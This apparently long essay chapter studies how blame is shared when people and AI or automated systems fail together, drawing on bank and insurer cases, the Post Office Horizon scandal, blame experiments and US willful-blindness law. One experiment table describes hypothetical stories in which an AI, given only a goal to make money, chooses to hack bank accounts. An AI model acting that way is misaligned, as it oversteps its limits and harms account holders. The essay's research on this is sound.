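Workers who have no such option sometimes make up explanations. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) studied a large German bank that gave its loan decisions to an AI tool in 2017. Consultants entered a customer's data and clicked a button labeled "make a decision". When the tool refused a loan, it produced a page of reasons, but these often made no sense to the consultants. One consultant was baffled when the page described a customer with an above-average income and no debts as having an "unstable financial situation".

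The consultants feared that customers would stop needing them, so they hid the page and gave their own reasons. One said it was convenient to cite new income thresholds due to inflation, since customers couldn't know otherwise. In a meeting the researchers observed, a consultant blamed a refusal on the customer's credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about. Rubel and colleagues described people who hide their own choices behind a machine. The consultants instead presented a machine's output as their own expert judgment, which was just as bad for customers, because someone given a false reason for a decision can't correct any mistake behind it.

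Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which presents the research to managers, adds that several customers noticed the consultants' uncertainty and that some moved to another bank. Most customers met a consultant only once or a few times over several years, so the consultants rarely learned that their explanations had failed. At a plant-breeding company where an AI tool chose seeds, Mayer and colleagues found that the seed sorters also began with vague explanations, mostly about color. But the sorters worked with the same supply chain managers every day, and the managers' questions pushed them to use the tool's actual output.

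Both studies are too small to show how many workers invent reasons. Lee and colleagues heard from only five people who had to explain loan decisions. Mayer and colleagues observed one bank for about 31 days, though they also conducted 70 interviews and conversations there over several years. But people seldom admit in a survey to misleading customers, so watching them is probably the best way to find out that it happens.

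### Whether human oversight can work

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may override it, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green makes two arguments against them:

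1. People cannot do what the policies expect of them. Experiments have found that people often follow bad advice from an algorithm, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart. Showing them explanations of the advice has not reliably helped.
2. The policies therefore legitimize flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm that would be unacceptable on its own, because a human will supposedly catch the errors. When the human fails to catch one, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

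The second argument uses Elish's observation about accidents to criticize the law, since a rule that requires a signature also creates someone to blame. Green would require agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

The first argument now looks less certain. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers four years of decisions about which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers also considered the details of each report, and they reduced the gap to 9 percent. The workers' effect on accuracy was harder to interpret.

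*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This is probably the most useful result for an insurer, because it comes from real work and concerns something managers can change. Managers can also make things worse. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers in which participants identified 18 percent fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee.

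Holding reviewers to account can make them more careful. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that people showed less *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Knowing more about AI did not reliably reduce the bias, since people with moderate knowledge relied on AI the most. An insurer should be careful about applying the finding on accountability to the clinician. If she is held accountable, she may open a file that she would otherwise have skipped, but she still can't see a letter that the system does not show, and she still won't have another 10.8 minutes for each case.

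*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for both sides of the dispute. The researchers worked with a large European savings bank that gave customers investment advice, either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. The banker did not make the advice worse, which counts against the fear that people will spoil good recommendations. Customers were also more likely to follow advice that involved the banker, because a person's involvement made it more appealing, not because they expected it to be better. Here the advice was good and customers benefited from following it, but the same appeal could help an insurer win acceptance for bad refusals, as Green feared.

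Green was therefore probably wrong if he meant that people can never oversee an algorithm usefully. The successful reviewers had their own information or real freedom to disagree, and an organization can find out whether its reviewers have either. His second argument still holds, because a reviewer with neither would satisfy most of the policies he examined.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The most damaging case of people taking the blame for a computer system involved Horizon, Fujitsu accounting software that did not use AI. The British Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999. Self-employed *subpostmasters* ran most of these branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally told the subpostmaster to cover it.

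Subpostmasters had to declare their accounts at regular intervals to keep trading, but they could not examine the data behind Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed a shortfall they could not explain, they could pay it themselves or declare that the money was there. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, called the helpline about a £2,000 shortfall, and it doubled when she followed the instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

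The people who could have checked the figures worked elsewhere. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had prosecuted people using records that others could alter and that the defendants could not inspect. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

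A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted using Horizon's data. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Williams concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

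At Three Mile Island, everyone knew within hours that something had gone wrong, and the argument was about whose fault it was. With Horizon, blaming the subpostmasters kept the software's failure hidden. To anyone who believed the software was reliable, a missing £2,000 looked like theft or carelessness, and each guilty plea made the software look more reliable. Post Office staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems, and some of those subpostmasters didn't learn for years that hundreds of others were.

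## Whom people blame when a human and an AI fail together

The Post Office had its own reasons to blame subpostmasters. Jurors and newspaper readers usually have less at stake, so they might judge more fairly. Researchers can test this by changing one detail of a story, such as whether an AI or a colleague made a recommendation, and seeing whether people assign blame differently.

If Elish is right about moral crumple zones, people will blame the insurer's clinician too much, because she was the last human to handle the claim. But they might instead blame the machine and be lenient toward whoever used it. Both could happen in the same case, because the clinician who approved the refusal and the manager who set the target behind it are different people.

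### Taking over from a machine

In an early study of cars, *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues found that people blamed the machine less than the human when the two shared the driving and both made a mistake. Franklin and colleagues, however, found more blame for automated drivers across the situations they tested, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026).

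Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, studied handoffs, in which a machine passes control or a decision to a person. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service read 16 accident reports about a mostly self-driving car that had told its driver to take over before the crash. They rated fault from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5 overall and below 28 for every report, though the reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long before the crash the car handed over control.

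Two more groups of 30 people compared the driver with either the AI's developers or the company that created it. They blamed the driver about as heavily, with averages of 12.5 and 15.4. Another 35 people answered separate questions about fault, blame, cause and legal liability, and gave nearly the same answer to each. Jurors may therefore struggle to distinguish these ideas, which the law treats as separate.

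The car results do not prove a bias, because people might blame anyone who was at the wheel during a crash. Avery dealt with this problem in an experiment with 130 people. They read about a judge who set bail at $40,000 for a Black man charged with assault and battery, when $5,000 was more usual. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail on charges that did not lead to a conviction, and researchers later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that an AI had recommended the amount, and half that a human expert had. In both versions the judge had to review every case, but judges in that court rarely rejected a recommendation.

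On a scale where 0 meant that only the judge was at fault and 50 meant that the judge and adviser were equally at fault, the average rating was 46.8 when the adviser was a human expert and 37.6 when it was an AI. The judge did the same thing in both versions but was considered more at fault when the adviser was an AI. Avery calls this *fumble bias*, the tendency to put most of the fault on a person who takes over from a machine, even when that person had little chance of doing well.

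In a final experiment with 80 people, half also read that research shows handoffs put the person taking over at a disadvantage. Their average was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. The text was so explicit that some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected. But a lawyer could make the same argument to a jury. The insurer's clinician would want jurors to know how little time she had for each case and what her screen left out.

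### When the AI is a teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift without a handoff. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a team of two that had mishandled loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either a second employee or an AI. The story didn't indicate which of them had made the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, either as observers or while imagining themselves as the human member.

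| What the team did wrong | Who judged | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against applicants | Team member | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified clients' financial information | Observer | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Put the wrong file numbers on applications | Observer | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Lent more than clients could repay | Team member | 58.9 | 48.5 |
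| Discriminated against applicants (repeated) | Observer | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discriminated against applicants (repeated) | Team member | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share of the responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI teammate, even when participants were judging themselves. This is surprising because people usually prefer to blame someone else. But in the first row, participants still blamed an AI teammate slightly more than themselves, though less than they would have blamed a colleague.

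Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see the human as freer to decide. In the study with falsified information and wrong file numbers, ratings of this freedom accounted for a little under half of the gap. Avery had suspected that people excuse machines because machines lack moral capacity. Nyilasy and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking, among other things, whether the teammate could tell right from wrong, and found that it did not explain the gap.

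If people assign blame based on how free someone seems to have been, they may blame a person who has formal authority but lacks the capacity to use it. The insurer's clinician is formally allowed to overrule the system, and people who know only this may assume that she had a real choice. Nyilasy and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest studying cases in which procedures restrict the human.

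The researchers did not preregister these studies, meaning that they did not publicly commit to an analysis plan before collecting data, so they had more freedom to choose which results to emphasize. Still, the effect appeared in all four studies, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. The slider is a bigger problem because any responsibility that participants took from the AI went automatically to the human. The results therefore cannot show whether participants blamed the human more or merely thought a machine could not be responsible. Participants also disagreed more about teams with an AI. In the case of the falsified information, their answers varied about twice as much as for two employees.

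### Leniency toward people who rely on a machine

In two other experiments, participants could change what people earned. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people at a German university solved ten visual puzzles. Each then chose to use either their own answers or an agent's to determine whether a third person got a bonus. The agent was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other, and the algorithm made mistakes as often as the participants did. The third person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and said in advance what they would do in each possible case.

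Participants were generous on average, even after failures. In the algorithm group, they gave decision-makers €0.85 when the decision-makers failed on their own and €1.30 when the algorithm failed for them, a significant difference. In the human-agent group, the amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, which did not differ significantly. After a success, neither kind of delegation significantly changed the amount.

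So relying on a machine softened the response to failure, while relying on a person did not clearly do so. But Feier and colleagues do not report a test of whether the two gaps, 45 cents for machines and 10 cents for people, differ. With about 75 people in each group, the difference between the gaps could be due to chance.

In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, delegating to another person did reduce punishment of the delegator, but the choice in that game was selfish, and the people who lost out could punish whoever had made it. In the puzzle experiment, failures were honest mistakes that earned the delegator nothing, and participants could adjust only the delegator's pay. A human agent may protect a delegator mainly by giving angry people someone else to punish.

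Participants made little use of the algorithm's protection from blame. About 56 percent delegated to the algorithm and 46 percent to a person, a difference that was not significant. They delegated mostly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a legitimate reason to delegate.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered experiment on advice instead of delegation. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 to make either the selfish or the generous choice. Then 633 Americans evaluated these decisions. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and the decision-maker lost three points for each one spent.

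| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment: human adviser | Points spent on punishment: AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Without any advice, a selfish choice drew 5.41 points of punishment. Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether an AI or a person had written it. The experiment was large enough to make a difference of more than about a third of a point between the two unlikely. An executive who blamed a consultant's bad advice would therefore have about as good an excuse as one who blamed an AI's. A selfish choice made against good advice drew more punishment than one made without advice, so an insurer that overruled a system's recommendation to pay might face more anger than one that had no system.

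Leib and colleagues also asked the evaluators to divide responsibility between decision-maker and adviser. When decision-makers followed selfish advice, the adviser's share was 37.8 percent for a human and 35.7 percent for an AI. The researchers had not planned to test this small difference, but it agrees with the findings of Avery and of Nyilasy and colleagues. The evaluators did not, however, spend more points punishing people who had followed an AI. The difference may have been too small for them to spend points on. The questions also differed, since the rating required evaluators to compare two parties, while the punishment concerned only the decision-maker.

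### Who chose the method

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, avoided the problem with sliders by asking participants to rate each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100. The participants, who were British and American, read stories about money stolen by hacking into bank accounts. The stories differed in who gave the instruction and who thought of hacking.

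| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User tells an AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| User tells an AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides by itself to seek money and chooses hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells a person to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 25 |

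Humans got more blame than machines for the same act. A person who chose to hack to reach a general goal got 94 points of blame, and an AI that did so got 74. But the user's blame fell from 87 to 50 when they gave the AI only a goal. So a vague instruction can protect the person who gives it from other people's blame, as well as making it easier to ask for something dishonest. The user in this story had an innocent purpose, and people would presumably be harsher if they learned that a manager had expected the wrongful method.

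People also blamed the user less when the story included more parties. In one version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who gave only a goal fell from 50 to 28, although the user did nothing different. Mentioning a developer that had skipped its safety tests also lowered people's ratings of this user, but their ratings of the AI changed little. Separate groups read these versions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Still, the result suggests that a company could look less culpable by naming all the software and suppliers involved, even if its conduct were the same.

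### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

A court cannot hold an AI legally at fault, so jurors who blame one have to assign that blame to another party. Nguyen and colleagues studied how 199 Americans acting as mock jurors did this. Each read two of four stories: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company behind it and the AI itself. After learning that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they divided it again among the other three.

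Of the 190 people who passed comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36 percent) put some fault on the AI at least once. They did so mostly in the stories about the manuscript and the deleted data, which the researchers had written so that the company helped cause the harm. One participant put 65 percent of the fault for the deleted data on the AI and none on the company, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion."

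Nguyen and colleagues use the term *blame leakage* for when the AI's share of the blame moves to the victim or the user instead of the company. They found it in 73 or 27 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how they counted. Three participants' answers to the manuscript story show why the figures differ. In that story, an editor gave an author's unpublished work to an AI, which revealed it to others. All three participants first divided the blame the same way, but each then changed the division differently.

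| | Author (victim) | Editor (user) | Company | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Participant A, second answer | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| Participant B, second answer | 12% | 41% | 47% | – |
| Participant C, second answer | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Participant B scaled up the other three shares proportionally to total 100 percent, so the company's share rose from 40 percent to about 47 percent (40 ÷ 0.85). Participant C more than doubled the author's share and reduced the company's.

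If the company should take on all the AI's fault, blame leaked in both B's and C's answers. Nguyen and colleagues found leakage by this standard in 71 of 97 answers, or 73 percent. If it is acceptable to scale up everyone else's share of the fault by the same factor, blame leaked only in C's answer. By that standard, the figure was 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent. They left out two answers that put all the fault on the AI, because no one else had a share to scale up.

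The choice depends on whether a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. Participant B made no new accusation against anyone, but the author would still lose money. If the author lost $100,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the author would be entitled to $90,000 under A's answer, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's.

Both percentages count answers, so they don't show how much of the AI's blame moved. There was also no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some participants may have just changed their minds about the author or the editor. That would make even the 27 percent figure too high.

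### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Avery and Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person working with an AI to a person working with another human, and found more blame when the partner was an AI. The other two studies compared people who used a machine to people who acted alone. Feier and colleagues found more leniency toward people whose machine had failed, and Leib and colleagues found less punishment after selfish AI advice than after no advice. These findings are compatible, because people may blame the insurer's clinician less for approving an AI's bad recommendation than for making the same mistake alone, but more than for approving the same recommendation from a colleague.

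The experiments also differed in other ways:

| | Who judged | Role of the AI | What blame could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | Potential jurors | Handed over control or gave advice | Nothing |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Observers and imagined team members | Teammate | Nothing |
| Feier and colleagues | The person whose bonus was at stake | Delegate | Money for the person judged |
| Leib and colleagues | Observers | Adviser | Money for both the judge and the person judged |
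| Carro and Lagnado | Observers | Carried out or gave an instruction | Nothing |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mock jurors | Tool that one party used | Nothing |

The AI's role probably affects blame most. People were blamed more when they made the final decision after a machine than when they gave a machine a task, especially if the machine chose a wrongful method itself. But the cost of blaming could also explain some of the difference. Humans with AI partners received extra blame when blaming was free, but not when Leib and colleagues made people pay to punish. Nobody has yet varied both the role and the cost in the same experiment.

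The moral crumple zone seems to be real but smaller than Elish's cases might suggest, at least among people who know the facts. In the bail experiment, an AI adviser shifted blame by only 9 points on a 100-point scale. The more important result for an organization may be that the same technology can move blame toward the clinician and away from the manager.

### From stories to courts and employers

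The participants in these experiments read a short story and accepted its facts. In court, lawyers dispute the facts, and the organization often holds the records that would establish them. People judging a subpostmaster in 2005 did not know that Fujitsu's staff could alter the accounts. An experiment in which everyone knows such a fact can't measure how much blame employees get when nobody outside the organization knows it.

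Jurors also deliberate together and hear from lawyers, whereas the mock jurors answered alone and online. These differences may affect how jurors treat money. In the last stage, Nguyen and colleagues showed the mock jurors how their percentages affected what each party paid. Many learned a rule with a threshold, where a small change in a party's share greatly changes the payment. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had learned rules without one.

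One participant who did cross the threshold raised the company's share from 10 to 51 percent, just enough to make it also liable for the other party's share. The participant justified this with an assumption that the story did not support. Such cases were rare in the experiment, but Eli Best and John Donohue found a related pattern in real verdicts. Juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on victims in states where doing so would bar the victims from any compensation. Other differences between the states could explain this, but real jurors may adjust their findings more often than mock jurors do.

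Real verdicts do not record how much jurors wanted to blame an AI, because the AI is not among the parties they can find at fault. Many disputes also end without a trial. Those over the Tempe crash ended in a settlement and a guilty plea.

The results of these experiments are even harder to apply to employers. A manager deciding whether to discipline the clinician may have chosen the system, so blaming her could protect him. He may also know that she is careful and hard to replace. None of the participants had such interests. Nyilasy and colleagues also measured only what people said about responsibility, not whether they would report an error or accept a penalty for it. Higher ratings of responsibility did not lead to more punishment in the experiment by Leib and colleagues, so we can't infer from a 10-point difference on a slider how many employees would lose their jobs.

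## Willful blindness and the ways organizations avoid knowing

The people who judged those stories knew all the facts, but the insurer's manager can say he did not know the system was refusing valid claims, because nobody told him. American courts can reject that excuse if he made sure nobody would tell him.

### The two-part test

The leading American case is about a deep fryer with an outer surface that stayed cool, patented by the French company SEB. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied everything except the fryer's cosmetic features and sold the copies to the American company Sunbeam. Pentalpha worked from a fryer bought in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings, and its president knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack them. He then hired an attorney to check whether the new fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell the attorney it was a copy.

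SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that SEB had to prove Pentalpha knew about the infringement, but that willful blindness would count as knowledge. A defendant is willfully blind if:

1. he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. he takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Court could not imagine why the president had kept the attorney in the dark, except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". The lower court had asked only for "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court thought this was too loose, because willful blindness has to be worse than recklessness or negligence. The insurer's manager could be in any of these states of mind:

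| State of mind | What the manager believes | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A test has shown him that the system refuses many valid claims | Keeps using it |
| Willful blindness | It very probably refuses many valid claims | Cancels the test that would confirm this |
| Recklessness | There is a substantial risk that it does, and nothing justifies taking it | Keeps using it, without avoiding any answer |
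| Negligence | He suspects nothing, though a careful manager would | Keeps using it |

English courts had punished willful blindness since the nineteenth century, but the modern American doctrine comes largely from Judge Browning's opinion in *U.S. v. Jewell* (1976). The defendant had driven into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. He testified that he did not know the marijuana was there. Some evidence suggested that he was lying, and some that he knew about the compartment, guessed what was in it, and avoided looking so that he would not be responsible if someone found the drugs. The trial judge told jurors that they could convict him either way, and the appeals court agreed.

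Under the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, jurors should not convict a defendant who was merely careless or foolish, or who actually believed that the car contained no drugs. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he stayed ignorant in order to have a defense, although some other federal courts have required this. A manager who cancels a test to save money, but also to avoid learning the answer, might therefore be willfully blind in one part of the country and not in another.

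A lot also depends on which fact the law requires the manager to have known. Suppose he believes that 5 percent of the system's 10,000 refusals are wrong. He is then practically certain, even without testing the system, that it makes wrong refusals. But he also believes that any particular refusal, including the stroke patient's, is 95 percent likely to be right. He does not meet the first part of the test if the law forbids knowingly refusing a valid claim, but he may well meet it if the law forbids knowingly running a review that ignores medical records.

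Willful blindness can satisfy a legal requirement of knowledge, but not one of purpose. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that convicting someone of helping with another person's crime generally requires proof that they intended the crime to succeed. In 2014, prosecutors charged FedEx with distributing drugs for illegal online pharmacies, and alleged that officials had repeatedly warned the company about them. They dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove knowledge and intent. An AI developer that avoids learning how criminals use its product has a similar defense, because even full knowledge of the misuse would often not be enough to convict it.

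### Whether it is as bad as knowing

Browning gave two reasons for treating willful blindness as knowledge. The first is that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not completely certain of. The second is that deliberate ignorance is just as culpable as knowledge. Sarch (2019) examines the second reason in *Criminally Ignorant*. In his main example, the chief executive of a car company suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead and never to mention the matter again.

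Sarch accepts that the executive does not know about the fraud. He thinks courts may pretend that the executive knows, but only if the executive is as culpable as someone who does. To check this, Sarch imagines a second executive who is identical except that he knows the tests are fake. If the first executive is at least as culpable as the second, punishing him for a crime that requires knowledge does not exceed what he deserves.

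Many courts assume that acting in willful ignorance is always as culpable as acting knowingly. Sarch, quoted by Webster (2021), holds that this is true only if the ignorance involves a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to inform oneself. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a criminal lawyer's reply to Sarch, breaks the argument into two stages. First, a person foresees a risk, knows that he could investigate it without undue harm, and wrongly decides not to. Later, he goes ahead despite the risk. The later act alone would be only reckless, and the earlier failure adds the rest of the culpability. Holly Smith's benighting acts have the same two stages, except that the person, such as someone who throws away an instruction booklet, may suspect nothing.

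Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented in both *Jewell* and *Global-Tech*, 35 years apart, and made several objections:

- **Willful blindness may not be as bad.** Kennedy asks whether a defense lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying is really as culpable as one who knowingly presents false testimony. Sarch's version can allow for this, because a lawyer may have good reasons not to question a client too closely. It would not help the insurer's manager, who has a duty to run his department properly and could have had a sample of refusals checked.
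- **The law says "knowingly".** Even if the two are equally bad, Kennedy thinks that judges should not extend a law by analogy. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, discuss the same problem in terms of the principle of legality, which forbids punishment without a law. Sarch replies that legislatures could write the rule into their statutes.
- **Courts may not need the doctrine.** A person who takes trouble to avoid an answer often knows it already, so a jury can treat the avoidance as evidence of knowledge. This would have been enough in many cases, perhaps including Pentalpha's. But it fails when an organization has arranged things so well that the person in charge really does not know.

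The objection from legality seems strongest in criminal cases, where people are entitled to rely on what a statute says. It matters less when a patient sues for compensation, since many civil claims do not require knowledge.

Sarch also thinks that existing doctrine excuses too many people. A manager who means to order a test each quarter, but always puts it off for something more urgent, has not deliberately chosen ignorance. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (2017), Sarch argues that lawyers, accountants and other professionals have an incentive to remain ignorant of clients' fraud in this way. He proposes that repeatedly and recklessly preserving one's ignorance should sometimes count as knowledge too. This would probably apply to more people in offices than the existing rule, since few of them ever have to order anyone not to tell them something.

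### When one employee suspects and another avoids

The Supreme Court's test describes one person who has both the suspicion and the motive to avoid confirming it. In a company, one person may have the suspicion and another the motive. Suppose the insurer's engineer thinks it very likely that the system misses hospital letters, and asks for money to check. A finance officer who knows nothing about hospital letters rejects the request along with twenty others. Neither was willfully blind, because the engineer tried to find out and the finance officer did not suspect a problem. The insurer therefore cannot be liable on the ground that one of them was.

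One solution is the legal doctrine of *collective knowledge*, which treats the sum of what different employees know as the company's knowledge. Its best-known case concerns James McDonough, a regular customer of the Bank of New England. American banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, McDonough handed a teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. A trial jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers but convicted the bank of 31 felonies.

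In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), Judge Bownes upheld a trial judge's instruction to the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". Under this instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a second employee knew another, the bank knew both. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. Bownes reasoned that large companies divide knowledge into small parts and should not be able to plead innocence because nobody put the parts together.

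The crime also required willfulness. The jury had to find either that one employee willfully failed to file a report or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations, and could not simply add together the states of mind of different employees. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable, but once decided not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". Employees speculated that he was a bookie, and a memo had reminded branches of the rule. The case therefore supports collective knowledge less strongly than it first appears, because the prosecution did not depend on combining pieces of information that were innocent on their own.

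Many later courts have refused to combine employees' states of mind to prove fraud or intent. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a federal appeals court held that courts must generally look for a company's intent to deceive investors in a particular official who made or approved the statement. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court rejected the use of collective knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. It worried that plaintiffs could establish a guilty state of mind by combining innocent pieces of knowledge held by people who had never been in contact.

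If one bank employee knows that a withdrawal was $12,000 and another knows that withdrawals over $10,000 must be reported, together they know enough to conclude that the bank must report this one. But a purpose can't be assembled from different employees' thoughts in this way. Adding the engineer's suspicion to the finance officer's wish to save money does not produce a wish to avoid the truth. Collective knowledge could therefore help to show what the insurer knew, but it cannot easily show that the insurer was willfully blind.

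Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep others in the company ignorant, courts should be able to treat the company as having the missing knowledge. If the insurer's operations director stopped the engineer's warnings from reaching the finance officer, the insurer could not rely on the finance officer's ignorance. This approach still requires a culpable employee, so it is narrower than theories of corporate intent without a human mind. It also fits engineered deniability better than simply adding up what employees know, because courts would look for whoever kept the information apart.

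### How an AI deployment can stay unexamined

An insurer can avoid learning about its system's mistakes in several ordinary ways. Whether any of them amounts to willful blindness depends on what the person responsible believed at the time.

The simplest way to avoid knowing is not to run a test. Suppose the engineer offers to compare 500 refusals with the full medical files, and the manager cancels the comparison because he expects bad results and does not want them in writing. He meets both parts of the legal test for willful blindness. If he cancels it because he sincerely thinks the system works well, he meets neither part, though he may be negligent. The hardest case is a manager who expects bad results and never answers the engineer's email. Sarch's definition covers a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps, but the Supreme Court spoke of "deliberate actions" and "active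 efforts", and a defense lawyer would argue that ignoring an email is neither.

Sometimes the insurer already has the data and nobody does the arithmetic. Suppose patients appealed 500 refusals last year and the insurer reversed 400 of them, a reversal rate of 80 percent. Anyone who sees that rate has a reason to check a random sample of all refusals, although the share that are wrong may be lower, because patients are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. A manager who has seen both numbers and tells an analyst to leave the rate out of his monthly report may be willfully blind. If one department counts the appeals and another counts the reversals, perhaps nobody suspects anything. Collective knowledge would be most useful here, because the two departments' numbers together give the reversal rate.

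An insurer can also decline to keep logs of which documents the system read. If it decided this before launch to save storage, nobody was avoiding a suspected fact, but if it switched the logs off a week after the first complaint about missing letters, the timing is evidence against whoever gave the order. Deleting logs often hides the facts more from patients and courts than from the manager. If he has already read the logs, deleting them is concealment rather than willful blindness.

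Companies often route sensitive findings through lawyers. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects what a client and lawyer tell each other for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If the insurer's general counsel commissions the test and receives the results, a court may never see the report, but the patient's lawyer can still ask the engineer what error rate she measured. A court would normally treat the insurer as knowing what its general counsel knows, though the manager may not know the results himself. This arrangement is an ordinary precaution if the general counsel proposed it because patients had threatened to sue, but the manager has a serious problem if he asked for it because he expected bad news and wanted to be able to deny having heard it.

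Finally, an organization can leave unwelcome advice in draft. Whoever found the advice unwelcome must have read it and so knows what it says, but the organization avoids having a final document that it would have to act on or show to others. Only people higher up can still be willfully blind, by knowing that someone asked for advice and taking care not to ask what became of it.

### Robodebt

The Australian government did several of these things with a program later known as Robodebt. From 2015 to 2019, it used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. The program spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights, and the government demanded money from people who could not show that the result was wrong.

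Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and then lost her job. She received benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. Averaging her earnings over the whole year would give A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 each time she claimed. This calculation is simple division and doesn't require AI. The Australian government used it to unlawfully claim at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

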